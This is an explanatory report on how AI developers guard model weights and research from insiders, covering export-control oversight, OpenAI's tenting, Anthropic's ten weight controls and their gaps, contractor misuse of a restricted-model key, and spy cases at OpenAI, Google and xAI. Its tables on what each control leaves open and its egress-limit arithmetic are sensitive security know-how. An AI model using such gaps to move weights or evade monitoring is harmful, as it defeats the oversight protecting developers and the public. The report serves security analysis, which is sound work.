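While the order was in force, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes the company made the change to comply. The change prepares Anthropic for another such order, but it does not show that the company knows every user's nationality. Commerce withdrew the requirement before Anthropic had to show that it could sort its users by nationality, so nobody has tested whether a developer could keep a public model running only for Americans.

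Anthropic put more visible effort into making its dispute with the government less likely to recur. It is drafting a scale for the seriousness of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores four things:

1. how far the bypass takes a user beyond what other tools can do
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack
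4. how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same things. It hopes such a scale will give developers and governments common terms for these risks. It was also setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses, and it invited outside researchers to submit reports. None of this binds the government, which could accept a low score and still decide the risk is too high.

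### What rules apply now?

No published BIS rule requires a licence whenever a foreigner uses an AI model over the internet. Sanctions still apply, as do the EAR's restrictions on particular users and uses. Model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, and the November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips and servers. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a company by sending it an is-informed letter.

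Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish a threshold for models under 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet placed elsewhere on the control list. Every developer would then know in advance what the government was worried about, whereas a secret letter to one company gives its competitors much less information.

The main arrangement for new models is the voluntary scheme from the June executive order. Officials reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress calls it a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", because a developer that refuses to take part could face export controls. The order rejects mandatory licensing, and the two cases from June are weak evidence of how officials would treat a company that refused. Still, in both cases the government decided who could use a new model first.

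Some critics still want the government to oversee AI. The think tank CEPA calls predictable oversight urgent, but it objects that Commerce disabled a model within a day of one company's complaint, even though the government had reviewed the model before launch. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

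Large developers have had more chance than others to learn what the scheme requires. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on 9 September that groups from the left and right were asking the White House to publish the scheme, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on a preview. The scheme was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Anthropic had done so when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable.

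## How do the companies limit what their own staff can reach?

OpenAI and Meta keep many of their own employees away from their most sensitive projects, and Anthropic has published a list of ten controls that protect its model weights. These measures make it hard for an employee to copy a huge file unnoticed, but they do much less to stop someone from leaving with an idea. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's and Meta's offices comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Outsiders cannot check how well each control on Anthropic's list works.

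### Tenting at OpenAI

Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people a spy could usefully recruit. If only 30 people in a company of thousands know how a new model works, other employees have little to reveal, even under pressure.

OpenAI uses a system it calls tenting, in which employees can see a project's code and data only after the company has admitted them to that project. OpenAI used the system for o1, a model it developed in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. People working on o1, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Futurism reported that OpenAI also limited where staff could discuss sensitive subjects such as new algorithms.

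Rules about conversation are harder to enforce than rules about files, because a server can block access to a file but can't stop two colleagues from talking over dinner. Tenting at least makes it clear who is allowed to know about a project, so an employee can't plausibly claim to have thought a colleague was on the list.

OpenAI took the same approach to its offices. By November 2026 it had "tented spaces" behind turnstiles and kept private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a later *Financial Times* report. Some sensitive labs require a fingerprint scan. This makes it harder to get in on a colleague's access, because employees can't lend a fingerprint as they could a badge, but it doesn't restrict what people do once they are inside.

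A hidden microphone can get around these limits. In October 2026 prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of planting a recorder in an executive conference room, which he denies. Someone planting a recorder needs to enter the room only once and doesn't need access to any project discussed there. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said the case showed why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Tighter limits on access to files would not have helped against a recorder, but stricter rules about who may enter the room and regular searches of it might have.

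OpenAI also restricts its computers' connections. It has air-gapped some systems, meaning they have no link to outside networks. Others are deny-by-default, meaning they block any internet connection that someone hasn't approved. The security team then only has to list the places staff need to reach, whereas the usual approach of blocking known dangerous sites requires it to think of every place an employee might send a file.

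This stops an employee from uploading files to a personal storage account and malicious software from sending them to its owner. Someone could still misuse the approved connections, and an employee could photograph a screen or carry data out of an air-gapped system on a portable drive.

### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to the *Financial Times* report that Constantin summarises. Limits on who can enter a building are easier to enforce than rules about who may discuss what, since a guard or a card reader can check people at the door. But if Meta has no further divisions within the lab, a researcher there could learn about all of the lab's projects.

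Meta's rule for vice-presidents is useful because it gives security staff at least one occasion to say no to executives, who know a great deal and are difficult to refuse. A security recruiter quoted in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) said that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like.

Google has disclosed less about how it separates its AI projects. The public information is mainly about how it prepares staff for approaches by strangers. There appears to be no comparable public account of xAI's internal controls, so they cannot be compared with those of its competitors.

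### Ten controls on Anthropic's weights

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has the most detailed public list of controls on staff access to model weights and gives the purpose of each control. The gaps in the last column follow from how the controls work.

| Group | Control | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Two-party control | Opening the weights without a colleague's agreement | Two people who collude, or a careless approver |
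| Devices and credentials | Only approved software runs on staff computers | Running malware or an unapproved copying tool | Misuse of approved software |
| | Physical security keys for logging in | Stealing a login through a fake website | An employee using their own key |
| | Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights | Reaching the weights from a personal computer | Misuse of a company laptop |
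| | Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Using a stolen session for long | Theft within the hour, or by someone who can log in again |
| Network | Egress limits | Copying terabytes quickly | Slow copying and small files |
| | Limits on where cloud systems can store weights | Saving a copy outside the protected area | Copying by a route that doesn't use cloud storage |
| | Separation of more and less sensitive networks | Breaking into an ordinary system and moving on to the weights | People who already work in the sensitive part |
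| | Sensitive operations only from approved networks | Using stolen credentials from elsewhere | Anyone on an approved network |
| Detection | Central logs with automated alerts | Going unnoticed | Theft that looks like ordinary work |

About half of these controls mainly hinder outsiders who pose as employees. A hacker who tricks an engineer into revealing her password still needs her physical key and one of Anthropic's approved devices. Even with a stolen login session, he has to work from an approved network, and the session soon expires.

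Suppose the engineer wants to steal the weights herself. She has the key and the laptop, and she is in the office. She still has to get a colleague to approve her request, find somewhere to put the file and move it out slowly enough to stay within the limit. Her actions also leave records that might trigger an alert.

The colleague's approval is the most important of these obstacles because it brings in another person before the theft begins. It works only if the colleague reads the request and is willing to refuse. People tend to stop looking closely when nearly every request is genuine. Anthropic noticed that its employees became less careful when reviewing commands written by its coding tool, because they almost never found a malicious one. Anthropic does not publish how many requests for weights its staff approve or refuse, and it redacted part of its description of two-party control.

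Approvals are also difficult to rely on because the people who can request access to the weights are among the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop. Two-party control may still deter some of them, since a thief would have to ask a colleague, who would remember the request.

### What changed by August 2026

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, has the same ten controls as the February list. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. In February, it had marked a redaction only on two-party control.

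The extra redactions do not show that the controls got weaker. Anthropic may have found new problems, or it may have described old ones more fully in the private version. It has good reason to hide specific weaknesses from thieves, but the redactions also keep readers from knowing whether a control has a minor exception or a serious one.

According to the August report, the job is getting harder partly because Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, some of which have less mature security than others. Each new site that holds weights needs the same protections, and more people work near the machines.

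### How an egress limit slows a thief

Copying two terabytes (16 trillion bits) at 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could start in the evening and finish before anyone came to work. If the connection is limited to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

| What someone copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
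|---|---|---|---|
| Full model weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of the size | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A large collection of code | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| A short description of a method | 10 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | Less than a hundredth of a second |

The sizes and speeds are examples. Anthropic describes its weights only as "multi-terabyte" and does not publish its limit.

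The limit gives the security team time to notice the copying and cut the connection, but if nobody reviews the traffic, it only delays the theft. In this example, a team that reviews unusual traffic once a week would have at least two chances to stop the copying before it finished.

The limit must also apply to the whole protected network. If each machine has its own allowance of 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls 100 machines can send a different part of the file from each, for a total of 1 gigabit per second, and the copy again takes 4.4 hours. The thief may not need the full file, because a model's weights still work fairly well when they are compressed so that each number takes up less space.

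Developers also have to copy weights for legitimate reasons, such as opening a new data centre. At 10 megabits per second, each of these copies would take 18.5 days too, so developers need faster routes for approved transfers and have to keep thieves from using them. This helps explain why some of the experts RAND consulted thought such bandwidth limits would ruin ordinary work.

### Secrets that fit in a message or a memory

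An egress limit doesn't protect a short research method. Even at the slow speed in the example, a 10-kilobyte description leaves the network in 0.008 seconds, and a limit low enough to stop it would also stop email. An employee could also remember the method and disclose it without sending anything over the network.

Monitoring can still catch some thefts of this kind earlier. An employee who wants a secret from another team may search for documents unrelated to her own work, and those searches leave records. But if she learned the secret by doing her job, there may be nothing unusual in the logs.

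Research secrets are also stored in places that the controls on weights were not built to protect. Huxiu describes a test in which the security company Cathedral looked for weaknesses at Anthropic by attacking software from outside suppliers. In less than 12 hours, its AI agents found meeting notes, pay records and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test reached a limited set of systems and no weights or code, but a rival might still learn a lot from those messages.

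Companies depend on staff to be careful in conversations. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gave employees security advice in 2026, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. One engineer in Google's AI division reported a woman who had approached him at a gym and later suggested lunch. Google's security team investigated, and he later heard that she was most likely a spy.

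The engineer's report shows what this kind of advice can achieve, but he had to become suspicious first. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that approaches may start with a business introduction or on a dating app, and rarely with a request for secrets. He recommended teaching executives to recognise manipulation and giving other people a way to step in when an executive won't listen (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). By the time someone raises concerns, the executive may be too attached to take them seriously.

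### What contractors can reach

Many contractors need to use a model but don't need its weights. Data-labelling companies, for instance, pay people to compare a model's answers and choose the better one. These people often work on the labelling company's systems, so the developer depends partly on that company's security and hiring.

In April 2026, contractors at some of Anthropic's vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. With it they could use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. To its credit, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it took about two weeks to find out. The company said that nobody had reached any weights or customer data. The ten controls on weights were of little use here because the contractors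 could use the model without having its weights.

A longer failure involved far more people, about 50,000 contractors whom only the vendors had vetted. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the contractors' traffic, about 133 million exchanges, without the filters that should stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the August report. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

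Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no concerning misuse. This is reassuring about these contractors' conduct but less so about Anthropic's control over their access, because the company didn't notice for eleven months that tens of thousands of people outside it could use its models without an important safeguard.

### Who runs the controls

Some of the people in charge of security at OpenAI come from American intelligence and law enforcement. In August 2025 the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA, according to the *Financial Times*. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, previously led security at the data analysis company Palantir. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in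 2024. He can question the company's security plans but doesn't run its daily checks.

Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency; and former senator Roy Blunt. The council's influence is hard to judge from outside because Anthropic can ignore its advice.

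Job advertisements give a better idea of the daily work. Huxiu describes an Anthropic advertisement for an internal risk investigator who would put "our people" first, ahead of data and infrastructure. The investigator follows up technical alerts, checks whether outsiders are targeting employees and conducts sensitive interviews. Anthropic and OpenAI both want investigators who can use three kinds of monitoring tool:

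- security information and event management (SIEM), which collects the company's security logs in one place
- data loss prevention (DLP), which looks for sensitive data leaving the company
- user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which looks for sudden changes in what someone does

Suppose an engineer usually opens about 20 documents a day and opens 2,000 one night. The behaviour tool raises an alert, and an investigator uses the logs to see which documents she opened and whether any of them left the network. The investigator also has to find out why she opened them, and may talk to her or her manager, since she may have joined a new project that afternoon.

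OpenAI now wants more experience from the insider risk investigators it hires. In early 2024 it advertised for an investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. An undated copy of OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* listing has a minimum of five years. In late 2026 it advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. Because these are different jobs, the salaries do not show how much pay rose for the same work.

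### How fast are the security teams growing?

The best-known figures come from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data. Reuters compiled them in November 2026, and Ma reports them as hires for counterintelligence jobs.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Revelio's figures for security roles at Anthropic and OpenAI both more than doubled in a year. It is less certain what Revelio counted, because Huxiu describes the same figures with a Chinese word for recruitment that could also cover advertised vacancies. Both companies may also have grown quickly in other departments, in which case security staff could have stayed at about the same share of the workforce.

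New hires don't show how large a team is, because people also leave. OpenAI has laid off some of its "insider risk" employees, according to The Information's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses*. Companies may struggle to fill these jobs. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that there were not enough people with relevant experience.

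Companies may have reasons besides protection for hiring former intelligence officers. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the trend to contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which it describes as a lifeline for AI companies whose market values might fall. This explanation is plausible for directors and senior advisers, who know how the agencies buy technology, but weaker for investigators who read security logs. The Revelio figures do not separate these two kinds of hire.

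### The cost to research and openness

Tenting made it harder for OpenAI's teams to work together and slowed development, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. One of them said "you either had everything or nothing", and added that this improved as OpenAI began admitting more people to the projects they needed. These are the impressions of a few unnamed people, and there are no public figures for how much time OpenAI lost.

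The loss is likely to be greatest when one team has already solved another team's problem. An engineer who doesn't know that a project exists can't ask its members for help. Two teams whose projects are kept secret from each other may spend weeks on the same fault. A company can reduce this waste by admitting more people to each project, but that gives a spy more people to approach.

In its public replies, OpenAI has mostly explained why it needs the measures. In 2025 it said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any particular incident, according to The Decoder. In November 2026 it told the *Financial Times* that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic told the paper it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Neither company addressed the complaint about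 slower research in these statements.

Staff may also become less willing to speak openly. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Huxiu, citing foreign media, reports that the security team looked through their personal phones during a leak investigation and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. The three denied leaking anything and wrote in an open letter that sudden dismissals were destroying the open culture OpenAI once valued. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

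The deleted messages make it hard to tell who is right about the leak. Either way, other employees may become more cautious, because they have seen that talking to an outside researcher can lead to an investigation. Tenting can also hide safety problems inside a company, since a researcher can't warn about a project she has never heard of. OpenAI could admit a few safety reviewers to every project, but they would then know more of its secrets than almost anyone else and would be especially valuable to a spy.

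## What do the known cases of insiders and spies show?

Four public cases involve people who had legitimate access to an AI company and allegedly abused that access. Only one, at Google, has led to a conviction, and no court has found that any of the insiders worked for a foreign state. The insiders allegedly sought documents, conversations and the use of a restricted model. None of the cases is known to have involved the theft of model weights, the asset that companies guard most closely.

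### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint. Alfozan was not authorised to use the room, where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments.

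*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a team that searches OpenAI's offices for listening devices found the recorder during a sweep. OpenAI told Forlini that the device transferred data in a way designed to evade monitoring, so network-monitoring software might never have detected it.

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report. The FBI also says he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met. Employees ask such questions every day, so an alert for each one would have been useless. He allegedly asked a chatbot more revealing questions through his wife's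 account, where OpenAI's security team would not normally see them. These included how to build a continuous recorder, listen live and encrypt the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan on 5 October entering and looking behind the television, where the recorder had been. Some later reports wrongly say this footage shows him planting the recorder. Around the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

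Forlini treats his return to the room as a continuing security failure. OpenAI told her that it had restricted his access to systems and parts of the office before dismissing him, but the public accounts do not say when it did so. The company was also coordinating the dismissal with the FBI, and the visit produced some of the clearest evidence against him, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI failed to keep him out or had a reason to let him in.

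It is also unclear how much he recorded. In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), prosecutors have since said that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government, and that he had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. If some of these recordings were made before 28 September, the eavesdropping went unnoticed for longer than the two days this recorder was in place.

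### Is there evidence that Saudi Arabia was involved?

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The complaint does not state what he meant to do with the recordings.

Prosecutors have described his Saudi contacts mainly to argue that he might flee. They say he was in regular touch with a member of the royal family, who told him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. They also allege that he planned to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket on 12 October, and that after his arrest his wife and infant son left the country on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).

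Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case held without bail on 19 October, citing a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bail the court set, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque.

On 24 November, Tse changed his mind and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

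The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. The next day they asked the court to put the defendant back in custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

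The Saudi contacts could have an explanation other than spying. The royal was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture, and officials might also help an engineer with a job offer at home to move, though this wouldn't explain a hidden recorder. His alleged use of an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers may matter more at trial. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the court filing that contains this allegation.

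Saudi Arabia is not on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, so security staff who watched only for links to the listed governments would have had no reason to look at him, whatever his motive turns out to be.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with top executives and the board, starting before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

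Their main complaint was that employees could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The code was so dense and complicated that a thief might once have struggled to find anything useful in it. AI agents can now search that much code quickly, so its complexity offers much less protection.

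OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service. Staff worried that a determined outsider could find important methods there. The worry was reasonable because a hacker had gained access to the company's internal messages in 2023.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents, as one of the five people confirmed. The reply and the complaint could both be true, since OpenAI may have restricted its most secret projects while leaving a great deal of valuable material open to thousands of people.

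The five people are unnamed, and former employees may have grievances. But Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar criticism under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's recent actions also suggest that it saw a problem. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, a month before anyone found the recorder.

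A spokeswoman said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". The sweep supports that claim, because it found a well-hidden device within about two days. But an employee who was not allowed in the executive conference room had apparently been able to walk in.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, was a software engineer at Google with access to confidential documents about its AI systems. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of these documents to a personal Google cloud account, according to evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he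 could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Software that looked for the original files would have missed the copies. The amount of data would not have attracted attention either. If a page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, which would take about five seconds to upload from a network limited to 10 megabits per second.

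According to the indictment, Google first detected uploads by Ding in December 2023, about 19 months after he began. These were newer uploads that he had made from China. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads only after it learned, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. He had also arranged for a colleague to scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China.

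The FBI arrested him in March 2024. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later added economic espionage, which requires proof that a defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him of both crimes in January 2026.

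Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing.

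Prosecutors had some evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state. He had praised China's national AI policies in presentations to investors, and had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, saying that he wanted to help China build internationally competitive computing power. But an entrepreneur looking for money might say such things without any arrangement with officials. The judge called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If he was right, Google took a year and a half to notice a poorly executed theft.

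In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, as MLex also reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions are consistent with the judge's ruling because the sanctions law covers people and companies that take part in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft, whether or not a government was behind it.

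### xAI's former engineer

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. According to the complaint, xAI discovered the copying a few weeks later when it reviewed logs from its security software, and Li then admitted at a meeting that he had taken files and tried to hide what he had done.

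The court soon temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that suit because xAI had not alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. Neither decision settled whether Li stole trade secrets.

This is the only one of the four cases in which the alleged beneficiary was an American competitor. xAI has an interest in claiming that competitor benefited from theft, since the two companies and their leaders have fought in court over other matters. Still, employees in other industries often copy files shortly before they leave, as alleged here.

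### The contractors' key

In spring 2026, contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview. They already had some access to Claude through their data-labelling jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April, according to The Next Web. By then, this route to the model had been open for several weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic has not reported any court case.

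The contractors may only have been curious, but someone more dangerous could have taken the same route. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated people who might want help with a chemical or biological weapon. It said such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, for instance testing models for dangerous behaviour.

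### False applicants and borrowed names

Some people try to infiltrate AI companies by applying for jobs. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

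Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The statement about false applicants is stronger than most because it describes something that has already happened. But Anthropic did not say how many there were, who sent them, how it caught them or whether it had hired any. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under false identities, often to earn money for their government, so an applicant using a false name may be more interested in the salary than in company secrets.

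Others impersonate real employees. In February 2026, hackers posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank and asked for comments on the military use of Claude. The security company Proofpoint attributed the email to TA419, a group it believes works for China, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). From July, the group posed as two former US officials and invited experts to join a fake AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages, it sent malicious files or tried to trick recipients into revealing their passwords.

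The group targeted fewer than ten people, mostly outside the AI companies. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the US makes AI policy, not to steal technology. Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets, which is common practice but does not prove who was responsible. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

Anthropic's controls could have done little here, because the hackers used its name without needing access to its systems. An analyst who received such an email could have protected herself by contacting the supposed sender at an address she already knew.

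### How the insiders came to light

| Case | What led to the discovery | Time before discovery | Court outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | A physical search | About two days for the recorder, possibly longer for other recordings | Charged, not yet tried |
| Ding, Google | An alert about later uploads, then news of his Chinese company | About 19 months | Guilty of trade-secret theft, cleared of espionage, appealing |
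| Li, xAI | A review of security logs, by xAI's account | A few weeks | Temporary order only |
| Contractors, Anthropic | An outside tip | Several weeks | No case reported |

Technical monitoring alone started only xAI's investigation. In Ding's case, monitoring raised an alert, but Google accepted his explanation and found the main theft only after learning about his second career. OpenAI found the recorder by searching a room, and Anthropic learned about the key from someone outside the company.

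Companies seem to have been better at reconstructing what a suspect did than at noticing the suspect in the first place. After the first discovery in each case, Google used its logs to trace a year of uploads, and OpenAI had camera footage of Alfozan near the room. OpenAI also says it used its own AI models to work out where the recorder came from and who had planted it.

### Which controls would have mattered?

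The controls described in the previous section would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. Two-party control and egress limits protect model weights, which are large files, but none of these people is known to have tried to take weights. A camera in the OpenAI conference room would have shown who put the recorder there, even if nothing had kept that person out.

Google could have blocked uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, or checked Ding's older activity as soon as it caught him uploading files. That check would have taken little effort because the logs already existed. It might have exposed the theft a few weeks earlier, but not 19 months earlier, when it would have mattered most. xAI's best time to investigate would have been when an engineer sold millions of dollars of stock, although most employees who sell shares are not stealing anything.

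Anthropic could have limited each key to the models its holder needed. A stolen key would then not have given access to Mythos Preview, even if nobody noticed the theft. Better background checks at the vendors would have been a weaker defence, since a contractor with a clean record can still find and exploit a flaw.

### The cases nobody has found

Four cases are too few to show which methods of detection work best, and they are not a fair sample. Four known cases would suggest about five disloyal insiders in total if companies catch eight in ten, but about 40 if they catch one in ten. The public record does not show which rate is closer to the truth.

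The cases missing from the table probably differ from the known ones. Alfozan allegedly left his identification in a bag with a recorder, and Ding advertised his company to investors while still on Google's payroll. A trained spy would be less likely to do either. The table also makes discovery look quicker than it is, because a theft that began in 2024 and is still unnoticed cannot appear in it.

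The lack of a known weights theft also does not prove that the weights are safe. The controls may have deterred or stopped everyone who considered stealing them, or a state service may have stolen them without leaving a trace. Anthropic drew a similar lesson when it discovered that it had left the biological-weapons filters off for contractors, which it said pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

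Even a detected case may stay private. A company can dismiss someone quietly to avoid embarrassment or a long lawsuit, and outsiders usually hear about it only if prosecutors bring charges, the company sues or someone talks to a reporter. Anthropic disclosed the contractors' misuse in its risk report, although no court case forced it to. Meta does not appear in the table, which could mean that it has had no such insider, has not caught one or has not disclosed one.

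## What do the companies report to police and intelligence agencies?

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to report. The laws that require reports focus on deaths, injuries and huge losses, which spying rarely causes directly. OpenAI worked with the FBI after it found a hidden recorder in its offices in 2026, but it reportedly did not tell the FBI when a hacker got into its internal messages in 2023.

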